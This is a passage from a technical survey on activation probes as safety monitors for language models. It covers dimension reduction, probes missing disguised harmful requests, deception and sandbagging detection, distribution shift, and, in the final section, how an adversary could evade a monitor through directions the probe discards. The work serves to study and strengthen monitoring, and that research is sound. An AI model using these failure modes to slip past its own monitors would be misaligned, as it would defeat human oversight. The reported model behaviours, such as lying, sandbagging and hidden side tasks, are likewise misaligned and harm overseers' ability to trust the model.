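| x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | 5% | 0.92 |

Keeping only the first component would lose most of the signal. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals y + e, which contains none of the disturbance, and no other score does better.

Linear discriminant analysis finds this direction by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. Here that matrix has rows (10, 9) and (9, 9), so the difference in means, (2, 0), becomes (2, −2). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) adds a multiple λ of the identity to this matrix to stabilise the inverse, which can greatly reduce accuracy. With λ equal to the average within-class variance, here 9.5, the weights are proportional to (1, −0.49) and the AUROC is 0.78.

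Adjusting for covariance helps with some labels but not others. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression, which takes covariance into account, was better than the difference in means at detecting deception and high-stakes conversations but worse at detecting sycophancy.

The best number of principal components can also differ between kinds of input. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector of malicious inputs for models that read both text and images. For text, the detector did best on validation data with 64 components in one model, 512 in another and 128 in a third. For images, it did best with the full activation in all three models, although 64 components did nearly as well in one.

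### Probes that miss disguised requests

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested the kind of probe that Han and colleagues use to detect harmful requests. The probe compresses the activation at the prompt's last token to 64 numbers and uses them to predict whether the request is harmful. Doda used Han and colleagues' published probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained similar probes for two other models, using only plain requests. The test set included plain harmful requests and disguised versions of the same requests.

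| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Disguised harmful requests caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Disguised requests caught after widening the probe to 1,024 numbers | 78.0% | 87.6% | 55.7% |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding requests flagged by the 64-number probe | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the disguised requests, but the last row shows that false alarms are already common.

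Keeping more numbers did not reliably improve detection, even though 1,024 numbers can retain a quarter of the dimensions of a 4,096-number activation. At intermediate widths, detection rose to 91.9% in Mistral and fell to 54.6% in OLMo3. A wider layer can represent more directions, but training on plain requests does not train it to use a direction along which only disguised requests differ. The failure is therefore partly due to the change from plain requests in training to disguised ones later.

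### What squared length can and can't show

To locate the missing signal, Doda subtracted the average activation of the harmless training prompts from that of the disguised requests that each probe had missed. The probe's row space, the subspace spanned by the weight vectors of its first layer, contained only 3.5% of this difference's squared length in Llama, 2.4% in Mistral and 3.2% in OLMo3. The rest lay along directions that the probe discards.

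These low percentages don't by themselves show that the probes will miss a request. The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests, even though the share inside the row space was only 9.0% to 12.6%. The probes also retained more of the missed cases' difference than chance would predict, since a random direction would have on average 64/4,096, or about 1.6%, of its squared length in a 64-dimensional row space.

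The larger problem is that squared length does not measure information. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the score x₁ − x₂ is a sufficient projection, but only half of the squared length of the mean difference lies along its weights. If the second coordinate were n/10 instead of n, the best weights would be (1, −10). The scores would be the same, but the share along the weights would fall to 1/101, or about 1%. A probe with weights (1, 0) captures all of the mean difference but has an AUROC of only 0.67.

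The mean difference also combines the effects of harmful content and disguise, because Doda compared disguised harmful requests with ordinary harmless ones. A monitor might lose nothing by discarding the part due to disguise. Comparing harmful and harmless requests in the same disguises would separate the two effects.

Doda also compares the disguised requests that a probe caught with those it missed. The difference between the two groups' average activations had a cosine of 0.32 to 0.39 with the plain harmful-versus-harmless direction, and 0.68 to 0.78 when both were projected onto the row space. Doda concludes that the probe catches a disguised request when the request's activation still resembles that of a plain harmful one. This is plausible, but some of the agreement is to be expected because the caught cases are by definition those the probe scored highly, and it was trained to score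 plain harmful requests highly.

The detection rates show that the probes miss many disguised requests, but the geometry doesn't show whether this is because they discard the wrong directions or because the last token's activation no longer contains the necessary information. Training a last-token probe on disguised examples and testing it on new ones would help distinguish these explanations.

### Which tokens to read

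Some of the evidence may be available earlier in the prompt. Doda located the original request inside 279 of the 696 prompts that the three probes had missed. In all 279, the probe that had missed the prompt scored above its threshold on at least one token of the request, but below it on the last token.

High scores also occur in harmless requests, which weakens this finding. An alarm based on the highest score at any token caught every disguised request, but it also flagged every harmless request in the harmful-sounding test set. In Llama, the highest score in each of those harmless requests averaged 0.998.

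Doda got better results by modelling the whole sequence of activations. The monitor reduces each token's activation to 64 principal components and fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and the other to harmless ones. Each model represents a prompt as a path between two hidden states, each with its own normal distribution of activations. The monitor compares how probable the prompt is under the two models. It recovered 652 of the 696 misses and flagged only 6% to 15% of the harmful-sounding harmless requests, fewer than the last-token probes did. But the test included no harmless requests in the same disguises, so it is unclear how much of this success comes from detecting the disguise. The results also show that high-variance directions can be useful, since the method chooses its 64 components by variance alone.

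*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four ways of combining tokens, all with linear scores on the same layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The rolling probe averages token scores over 16-token windows and takes the highest average. The table shows AUROC on complete responses, followed by results for monitoring responses as the model writes them.

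| Probe | AUROC on complete responses | Harmful responses caught during writing | Safe responses with a false alarm during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| Rolling | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% |

On complete responses, the small differences between the last three probes could be due to chance, as the test set had only 829 responses. While responses were still being written, the last-token and rolling probes differed widely. The last-token probe was trained on the ends of complete responses, so it may have been unreliable partway through one.

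The rolling probe also takes a maximum, yet it had few false alarms, while Doda's maximum flagged everything. One likely reason is that averaging over 16 tokens smooths out isolated peaks. Another is that Guan and colleagues trained their probe with the maximum in place, so any peak in a safe response counted as an error, whereas Doda applied a probe trained on last tokens to every position.

An attention probe can represent a plain average by giving every token equal weight, but it has to learn its weights from data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes whose input was each activation's angles to 600 reference activations. Attention probes did consistently worse than averaging when the training classes were unbalanced. The paper suggests that when unsafe examples are rare, training does little to teach the probe which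 tokens to attend to. With ordinary activations and a single model, the two kinds of probe performed about equally well.

The best choice of tokens also depends on the model. Azov and colleagues compared the last token with an average over all tokens, on text and on images, in two models. The last token did better in three of the four comparisons, and on text the average gave false-positive rates above 80%. The exception was images in Gemma 3, where the last-token detector missed all 140 examples in one set of prompt injections (inputs with planted instructions meant to override the developer's). Averaging reduced the misses to 24%. In Phi-3.5, the last-token detector caught all 140, so the last token did contain the information needed to detect them in that model.

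### Linear and nonlinear probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared linear and nonlinear probes at much larger scale. They trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, using about 163,000 transcripts from 28 sources, and then tested them on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task. Their four designs were:

- a linear probe on a single token, averaged over layers;
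- a small neural network on the same token, also averaged over layers;
- a covariance probe, which reads many tokens and layers and uses both the average activation and how activations vary together across tokens;
- an axial probe, a small transformer that reads the same tokens and layers.

On all the larger models except Kimi K3, the four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.89, the small network 0.94, and the covariance and axial probes, which read many tokens, 0.98. Since the linear probe and the small network read the same token, the gap between them suggests that the linear probe's weighted sum missed something that a nonlinear function could use. The further rise to 0.98 could come from reading more tokens or from greater flexibility, because the covariance and axial probes differ from the small network in both respects.

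Simple probes were enough for some labels. All four designs reached at least 0.98 at detecting false answers on politically sensitive topics, on every model except the smallest. But the covariance and axial probes did consistently better when a hint had led the model to give an answer it did not believe.

The way Hollinsworth and colleagues collected activations may have helped the single-token probes. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted a question about whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for, then took the difference between the probe's scores for a "yes" and a "no" answer. This removes anything the context adds equally to both scores, just as x₁ − x₂ removed the disturbance. The question might also prompt the model to gather the relevant evidence at the final tokens. Without such a question, a last-token probe depends on the model having already done this.

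Comparisons with monitors that read the text also indicate what probes miss. Guan and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on the same 20,000 examples as the probes had an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.982 for the best probe, so the text contained evidence that the probes did not use. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on agents, the best probe did slightly better than the strongest text monitor (0.987 compared with 0.977). That monitor read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, and had no special training for the task.

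### Features that other features hold down

Some monitors read features instead of the activation. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, study features from transcoders, which re-express the computation of one part of a layer as a long list of numbers. About 99% of these features are zero on any prompt. A feature may be zero because nothing in the input activates it, or because other features push it below its threshold. A monitor that reads only this feature can't tell which happened. The difference can matter for safety, because Swain and Dutta found suppressed features that affect whether a model refuses harmful requests.

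One score combines how strongly the input drives each feature and how strongly other features suppress it. A linear probe on these quantities separated harmful requests that the model refused from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.788 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.719 in Qwen3-8B. A linear probe on all the active features reached only 0.668 and 0.421.

The paper defines the drive as a weighted sum of the coordinates of the average activation, and the suppression as a weighted sum of the values of other active features. A linear probe given both sets of numbers could therefore calculate either quantity, so this result doesn't show that the activations lack the information. An AUROC of 0.421 is also worse than guessing, which suggests that the probe on active features had trouble learning from so many inputs. The experiment does support the conclusion that the threshold inside each feature discards information,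 and that adding it back in a convenient form makes the label easier to learn.

### Does harmfulness have one direction or several?

Several studies seem to count the directions involved in harmfulness, but none of them measures the structural dimension.

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a single direction. The team trained 55 probes for different kinds of harm, and the probes' weights nearly line up at most layers. They also steered the model by adding the main direction to its activations, which almost eliminated harmful output and reduced the model's usefulness only slightly.

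But a direction that works for steering may be a poor one to monitor. In the example with x₁ and x₂, adding (2, 0) to every safe activation would give them the same distribution as the unsafe ones. Yet a monitor that reads only this direction has an AUROC of 0.67, because it discards the coordinate needed to cancel the disturbance. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar difference between steering and probing in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

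Doda favours several directions, partly because no single basis vector of the probe's row space had a cosine above 0.29 with any of the mean differences measured. However, only 9.0% to 12.6% of the plain harm direction's squared length lay inside the row space, so its cosine with any vector there could not exceed 0.30 to 0.35. If the highest cosine was 0.29, that one basis vector accounted for at least two-thirds of the squared length the probe could read, which suggests a dominant direction in at least one of the models.

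Other studies find different directions for different activations or labels. *HARC* (2026), a paper on safety training, uses the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to calculate a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at a position after the instruction. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* uses a separate harm direction for each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the projections of harmful prompts onto these directions stay close to zero up to about layer 8, then grow through the middle and late layers.

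These findings are compatible with a structural dimension of 1 at each layer and token position, because each combination of layer and position supplies a different X. Jiao and Anderson found nearly perpendicular directions for different labels, which is also compatible with a structural dimension of 1 for each label, but a monitor for both kinds of harm would need both directions.

### Shared subspaces do not rule out a small central subspace

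Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that no separate subspace for safety exists. They gave several versions of five language models 5,000 maths problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets. For each dataset, they took the subspace spanned by the leading directions that account for a chosen share of the activations' total squared size, then measured how much these subspaces overlap. To compare two subspaces, they described each by a set of perpendicular unit vectors, summed the squared cosines between every vector in one set and every vector in the other, and divided by the smaller subspace's number of dimensions. The result is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other.

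Every pair of datasets overlapped more than a pair of random subspaces would. The two harmful datasets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths problems. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that models process safe and unsafe prompts through shared representations and that safety is not linearly separable.

The overlap supports the claim about shared high-variance directions but not the claim about separability, because two groups can span the same subspace and occupy different parts of it. In the example with x₁ and x₂, safe and unsafe cases have exactly the same leading direction, so the overlap is 1, yet x₁ − x₂ separates them with an AUROC of 0.92. If the variance of e were 0.01 instead of 1, x₁ − x₂ would separate them almost perfectly, and the overlap would still be 1. The central subspace here is one-dimensional and nearly perpendicular to the leading direction.

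The choice of datasets supports the same point. Maths problems and harmful prompts differ so much in topic that a simple probe should separate them easily, however much they overlap.

Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the main directions of earlier alignment training. This made the models less harmful, but also worse at maths. If useful and harmful learning share directions, a defence that deletes those directions will also remove some useful learning. A monitor reads directions without deleting them, so it can use one that also serves other purposes, as long as the unsafe probability depends on it.

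## Does a subspace that suffices in training still suffice when inputs change?

A projection that is sufficient on the training inputs stays sufficient on new inputs under two conditions. Each activation must keep the unsafe probability it had in training, and no activation may occur that was impossible there. The equation p(x) = g(B'x) then still holds wherever the monitor runs, even if rare activations have become common. When distribution shift breaks one of these conditions, a monitor can fail in three ways:

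- Missing information: the subspace it keeps no longer separates safe from unsafe cases as well as the full activation does.
- Wrong weights: the subspace still contains the information, but the probe combines its directions in a way that suited only the training data.
- A changed relation: the same activation now has a different unsafe probability.

For example, suppose y is 1 in unsafe cases and −1 in safe ones, both equally common, and an activation has two coordinates:

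x₁ = y + e₁ and x₂ = cy + e₂.

The noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent and standard normal. In training, c is 2, perhaps because the unsafe examples share a writing style that affects x₂. In use, c may be 0 or even negative. The log-odds of unsafe behaviour are 2(x₁ + cx₂), so x₁ + 2x₂ is a sufficient projection in training. The table shows this projection's AUROC for three values of c.

| c | x₁ + 2x₂ | x₁ alone | Best probe for that c |
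|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (training) | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| −1 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

When c is 0, a monitor that keeps only x₁ + 2x₂ is missing information because it can't recover x₁ from the sum, whereas a monitor that keeps both coordinates only needs new weights. For a single linear probe, missing information and wrong weights are the same failure, since the weights are the projection. The log-odds given both coordinates have also changed, from 2x₁ + 4x₂ to 2x₁, but the relation between x₁ alone and the label is the same for every c.

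Weights can also be wrong when the relation has not changed, for example when redundant copies of a signal start to differ only after training. A lower score doesn't prove that any of these failures occurred, because the new cases may be harder to tell apart. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a probe explained 64% of a quantity's variance on the original data and 40% on shifted data. The raw scores did not reveal whether the model's representation had degraded or the new data carried less information.

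### Missing information or wrong weights?

A designer can distinguish these two failures by training a new probe on the new inputs while keeping the old subspace. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this with deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained the probes on role-playing scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to lie, then tested them on three other datasets. In two, the model acts as a stock trader and either reports on its insider trading or answers a direct question about it. In the third, sandbagging, the model deliberately performs badly on some tasks.

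Probes trained on the role-playing data had AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on the three new datasets. Yoo and Skapars took the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations and trained probes within them on each new dataset. These probes had AUROCs of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 on held-out cases. The old components therefore contained most of the information needed, and the original probe had combined them badly. This doesn't show that the 100 components are sufficient, since a probe trained on the full activations of the new datasets might do better.

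Yoo and Skapars also looked for a smaller subspace in which the original training data would give the right weights. They repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on the new dataset, but always fitted the weights on role-playing data. The search kept 15, 8 and 14 components on average. The resulting probe reached an AUROC of 0.929 on the insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, closing most of the gap on both.

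The search used labels from the new datasets, so a designer could not use it to prepare for unfamiliar inputs. Its success is also limited evidence for a general deception subspace. If the sign of each component's relation to the label were random in each new dataset, about half the components would keep their original sign by chance. A search that selected those components would succeed even if none of them represented deception in general. Cross-validation shows that the selection works on new cases from the same dataset, but not that it works on another dataset. Five components appeared in the sets chosen for two of the three datasets, and none appeared in all three. Random sets of the same sizes would share about four.

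Most of these components had low variance, while the original probe relied mainly on the first dozen. Choosing the same number of components by variance did much worse on the two harder datasets. Ranking components by the original probe's weights did no better than using the full activation.

To select components without new labels, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the role-playing examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how likely that contrast was to help detect deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that received a 6, the highest rating given, in two separate runs. This raised the AUROC on insider trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the search that used labels. On sandbagging, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap, and the monitor would still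 be poor.

Earlier work found the same pattern in other neural networks. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) froze a network's learned features and retrained only its last linear layer with labels from the new domain. This worked almost as well as including the new domain when training the whole network, although it was about 5 percentage points less accurate on a few domains.

### Why discarding directions can help

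Discarding directions can make a monitor more reliable on new inputs if their relation to the label was unstable. In the two-coordinate example, discarding x₂ lowers the training AUROC from 0.999 to 0.92, but the AUROC then stays at 0.92 however c changes.

Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2024), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, prove a result of this kind for a linear model. A hidden factor H affects both the measurements X and a continuous outcome Y:

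X = ΘZ + ΔH + W and Y = β'X + γ'H + U.

Here Z is a signal whose distribution never changes, W and U are noise, and the columns of Θ and Δ are perpendicular. The best linear predictor of Y has weights

β + M⁻¹ΔVγ,

where M is the average of XX' and V is the average of HH'. These weights generally change when the spread of H changes. But if the predictor uses only the directions in Θ, which H does not affect, the best weights are the same in every environment.

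For instance, let the outcome be a severity score equal to x₁ + H plus noise, and let x₂ be H plus independent noise of variance 1. If H has variance 9 in training, the best weight on x₂ is 0.9, and ignoring x₂ would raise the squared error by 8.1. If the variance of H falls to 0.1 in use, the old weight adds 0.81 to the squared error, whereas ignoring x₂ adds only 0.1. A designer who ignores x₂ gives up accuracy under training conditions in exchange for stability when conditions change.

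Dharmakeerthi and colleagues look for stable directions by penalising those along which the second moments of X (the averages of squares and products of its coordinates) differ between training and use. The method needs no labels from the new environment, which suits monitoring because developers have plenty of unlabelled traffic. However, it relies on their model of how the data change. If c changed from 2 to −2 in the earlier example, the relation between x₂ and the label would reverse but the variance of x₂ would stay the same, so the penalty would not rule out a monitor that read only x₂.

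*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) instead uses labels from several environments. It takes cases with the same label, compares their covariance matrices in two environments, and keeps the directions in which the matrices are the same. The difference-of-covariances method also compares covariance matrices, but between the two labels, and it keeps the directions in which they differ.

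Discarding directions can also make new inputs look more like the training inputs. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) proves that a linear projection cannot increase a standard measure of the difference between the training and new input distributions. This helps methods that reweight training examples to resemble the new inputs. But reweighting does not correct for a change in the relation between inputs and labels, as Dharmakeerthi and colleagues point out. Matching the distributions is also not enough, since a projection that discarded every direction would make them identical but leave no information.

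Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose a small subspace without using the probe's training data. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same questions in different roles, such as a "spin doctor" or a "fact checker", and averaged its activations for each role. They then trained probes on activations projected onto the first three principal components of these averages. Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, these probes transferred better than probes on the full activation for most pairs of training and test sets. Some did worse when both sets came from the same dataset, which would be expected if the discarded directions carried information specific to that dataset.

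Part of the gain may simply come from less overfitting. The training sets had 84 to 599 examples, and a probe with three weights has far less room to fit noise than one that uses all 3,072 coordinates of the full activation. Some test sets were also very small. With 22 cases, half of them sycophantic, an AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 0.13.

### Wrong weights or a changed relation?

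When a probe fails on a new distribution, retraining it there cannot show whether its original weights were wrong or the relation between activations and the label changed, because retraining would fix either problem. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for whether a model's answer is correct still worked when trained and tested on each distribution separately, and concluded that the relation between activations and correctness appears to change. A more direct test is to train one probe on all the distributions together. If it does as well as the separate probes, a single set of weights can work for all of them.

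In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained linear probes to distinguish true from false statements of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). A probe trained on any one type worked on the others. But these probes performed barely above chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user. They also failed when the prompt asked for dishonest statements, so that true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on all the datasets performed well on each of them, which suggests that the narrower probes had the wrong weights.

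Ying and colleagues show that truthfulness probes can have low cosines with one another and still share a general direction, because each probe may mix that direction with others specific to its training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues against a universal direction because most pairs of its probes had a cosine below 0.5, but this result does not exclude one.

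The ordinary cosine also predicted transfer poorly, explaining 56% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets. A version that takes the covariance Σ of the test data into account explained 98%:

w_A'Σw_B / √(w_A'Σw_A · w_B'Σw_B).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Unlike the ordinary cosine, it does not depend on the coordinate system. A designer can't use it to predict problems with an unfamiliar kind of input, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on that kind of input.

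### When training data can't separate truth from a correlate

If a label and some correlate of it agree on every training example, a probe can learn the wrong weights no matter how many examples it has. Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In the experiment, a prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit always equals the answer the task prescribes, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be tracking either one. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1.

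Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on this game until it always lied to rivals. At the final layer, probes trained on ally cases to detect the truth had a mean AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases across three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000. The 0.006 means that the ally-trained probes ranked the rival cases almost perfectly in reverse, so the information was still there. A monitor's designer could mistake that score for a sign that the model had learned to conceal what it knew.

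Testing the probe on more ally cases would not reveal the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained under one prompt with a probe trained under another. Both classified every held-out ally case correctly under the first prompt. On the same rival cases, the first probe had an AUROC for the truth of 0.080 and the second had 0.986.

The remedy is to include training cases in which the truth and the prescribed answer differ. This requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if the model has never been caught lying. The probes trained on both kinds of case also had about twice as many examples, and they may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu partly addressed the concern about copying with a version in which the model had to compute the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which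 makes simple copying unlikely.

### Moving a probe to a successor model

A new version of a model produces different activations even for the same inputs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, and the other was the developer's chat version. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors. Yet the probes' AUROCs changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out types of prompt from the training benchmark, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another source.

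One reason is that AUROC is not very sensitive to rotation. If both classes form round normal distributions of equal spread and the only change is a rotation by θ, a probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. A rotation of 30 degrees would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to 0.87. On the models trained on written reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% this formula predicts.

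A possible explanation is that a successor adds a new difference between safe and unsafe prompts along directions that the probe discards. The angle then grows but the probe's scores stay the same, and the probe cannot use the new difference to tell the prompts apart. Probes trained on the successors themselves had AUROCs 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the transferred ones, so the loss was small.

Performance fell more when the dataset changed than when the model changed. A threshold that flagged 90% of unsafe prompts in the training benchmark flagged only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from the other source.

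Transfer may also depend on which token positions a monitor reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred well from base models to their successors at the tokens of the text, but only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. The probes for harmful requests averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, without chat formatting, so their success may not extend to monitors that read the answer position.

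For some labels, further training moves the relevant directions apart. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but in the chat versions it was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

If harmful and harmless training requests differ in topic, a probe can do well just by detecting dangerous topics. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this with 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. For example, a request for help deploying malware can use much the same vocabulary as a request for help analysing it.

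Schwarz trained difference-in-means probes on five models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. The probes' AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test set but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the matched pairs. At thresholds set in advance, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. With new thresholds chosen on some of the pairs, the probes still had an average error rate of 23% to 33% on the others.

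Training new probes on matched pairs raised the AUROC to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models Schwarz tried, so the activations contained useful information. But the new probes used the last token of the request, while the original probes took the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens, mostly at other layers. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the original probes had the wrong weights or taking the maximum had already discarded the information. A classifier using only word counts also reached 0.955 when trained on the pairs, so some of the improvement may come from differences in wording.

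A probe trained on broader data did better, even without matched pairs in its training set. Schwarz trained it on about 3,000 requests from 43 categories and corrected the difference in means for covariance. Its AUROC on the matched pairs was 0.945 to 0.974. At thresholds set in advance, it caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. This probe also averaged over tokens, so the gain could come from the data, the covariance correction or the averaging.

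These requests also show how the relation itself could change. As Schwarz notes, whether a request is harmful can depend on the user's role and authorisation, which the text may not reveal. A hired security tester and a thief might ask the same question about breaking into a server. If one product has many more testers among its users than another, the same activation will have a different probability of coming from an unsafe request in each. No choice of subspace can correct for this, because the model doesn't have the missing information.

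### Longer inputs

Whether a monitor works at all can depend on the length of the input. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for cyberattack requests on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on inputs including prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table shows the error rates of five probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
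|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear, peak of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |

Both linear probes learn their weights from the plain average and differ only in how they combine token scores in use. The first probe therefore missed cases because averaging over a very long prompt diluted the information it needed. The second probe used the peak of a running average, which recovered that information but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations, which were deliberately about cybersecurity.

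The attention probe was flexible enough to handle long prompts but had not learned suitable weights from short ones. Training it on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times the resources. The rolling probe, which takes the highest attention-weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, did nearly as well without training on long prompts. Multi-turn attacks were harder to detect. All five probes were trained on such conversations, but those with reasonable false-alarm rates still missed at least a quarter of the attacks.

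### Pooling directions across known groups

If a designer knows which groups the inputs come from, such as short chats and coding tasks, the monitor can keep every direction that matters in any of them. In *Sufficient Dimension Reduction in Regressions with Categorical Predictors*, Chiaromonte, Cook and Li (2002) define such a subspace, the partial central subspace, as the smallest subspace S for which the label Y is independent of the activation X, given the group W and the projection of X onto S. They prove that it equals the sum of the groups' own central subspaces, which is the set of all linear combinations of directions from those subspaces. If unsafe behaviour depends on x₁ in chats and on x₂ in coding tasks, the partial central subspace is the plane of x₁ and x₂.

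Their estimation method centres the activations within each group, applies sliced inverse regression to each group, and combines the results. With a yes-or-no label, each group contributes one direction, so ten groups can give up to ten directions.

The method also handles the earlier example in which opposite differences in x₁ cancelled between chats and coding tasks, because each group still contributes the x₁ direction. The linearity condition must hold within every group, and the simplest version of the method assumes all groups have the same covariance matrix.

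A monitor that uses this subspace must know the group of each input. In that example, a high x₁ means danger in chats and safety in coding tasks, so x₁ is useless without W. If the monitor must infer the group from the activation, it may need more directions. Chiaromonte and colleagues illustrate this with data on 202 athletes. Their analysis needed two directions to predict lean body mass when it left out the athletes' sex, but only one when sex was included. The extra direction probably distinguished men from women.

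When the group can be determined from the activation, the smallest subspace that suffices may not be unique. For example, if x₂ is constant within each group, x₁ and x₁ + x₂ carry the same information once the group is known. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (2026) gives a case where two of these smallest subspaces have no direction in common.

The partial central subspace cannot cover a group that the designer never sampled, because the sum includes only the groups in the data. If unsafe behaviour in a new group depends on x₃, the data on x₁ and x₂ would not reveal it. Even if the behaviour depends only on directions already in the subspace, it may combine them differently, as chats and coding tasks do with x₁. The designer would then need labelled examples from the new group, but far fewer than a probe on the full activation would need, because a probe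 on the subspace has only a few weights to learn.

If groups resemble each other, a designer can sometimes estimate the subspace for a group that was not sampled. *Dynamic Partial Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2019) lets the subspace vary smoothly with a continuous group variable. If that variable were conversation length, a designer could estimate the directions for a length between two sampled ones. Ordinary falsehoods and sycophantic lies are not ordered along such a variable, so the method cannot estimate the directions for one from the other in this way. A designer who had sampled only the five types of statement that Ying and colleagues used could have held out each type in turn and seen good transfer every time, but the resulting probe would have missed most sycophantic lies.

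## What can an adversary gain from discarded directions, and what can a defender guarantee?

Distribution shift can be deliberate. Someone who wants harmful help from a model can look for inputs that the monitor scores as safe, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. The average loss of a projection is then a poor guide to the risk, because the adversary chooses the inputs.

### Danger has to vary within a fibre

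For a linear probe on a 4,096-number activation, each fibre is a flat 4,095-dimensional space of all the activations with the same score. Only its reachable part, the activations that some input can produce, matters for safety.

An adversary can evade the monitor by moving along discarded directions only if the unsafe probability p varies among the reachable activations in a fibre, which is a set of activations with the same projection. A projection that is sufficient for every reachable activation therefore rules out this kind of evasion, although the monitor can still have the wrong weights.

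Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made a similar distinction for image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when the true class does not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true class changes. To study excessive invariance, they built a network that they could run backwards from its final vector to an image. The classifier read only part of that vector. They combined the part it read for one image with the part it ignored for another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but got the same scores as the first image for all 1,000 classes.

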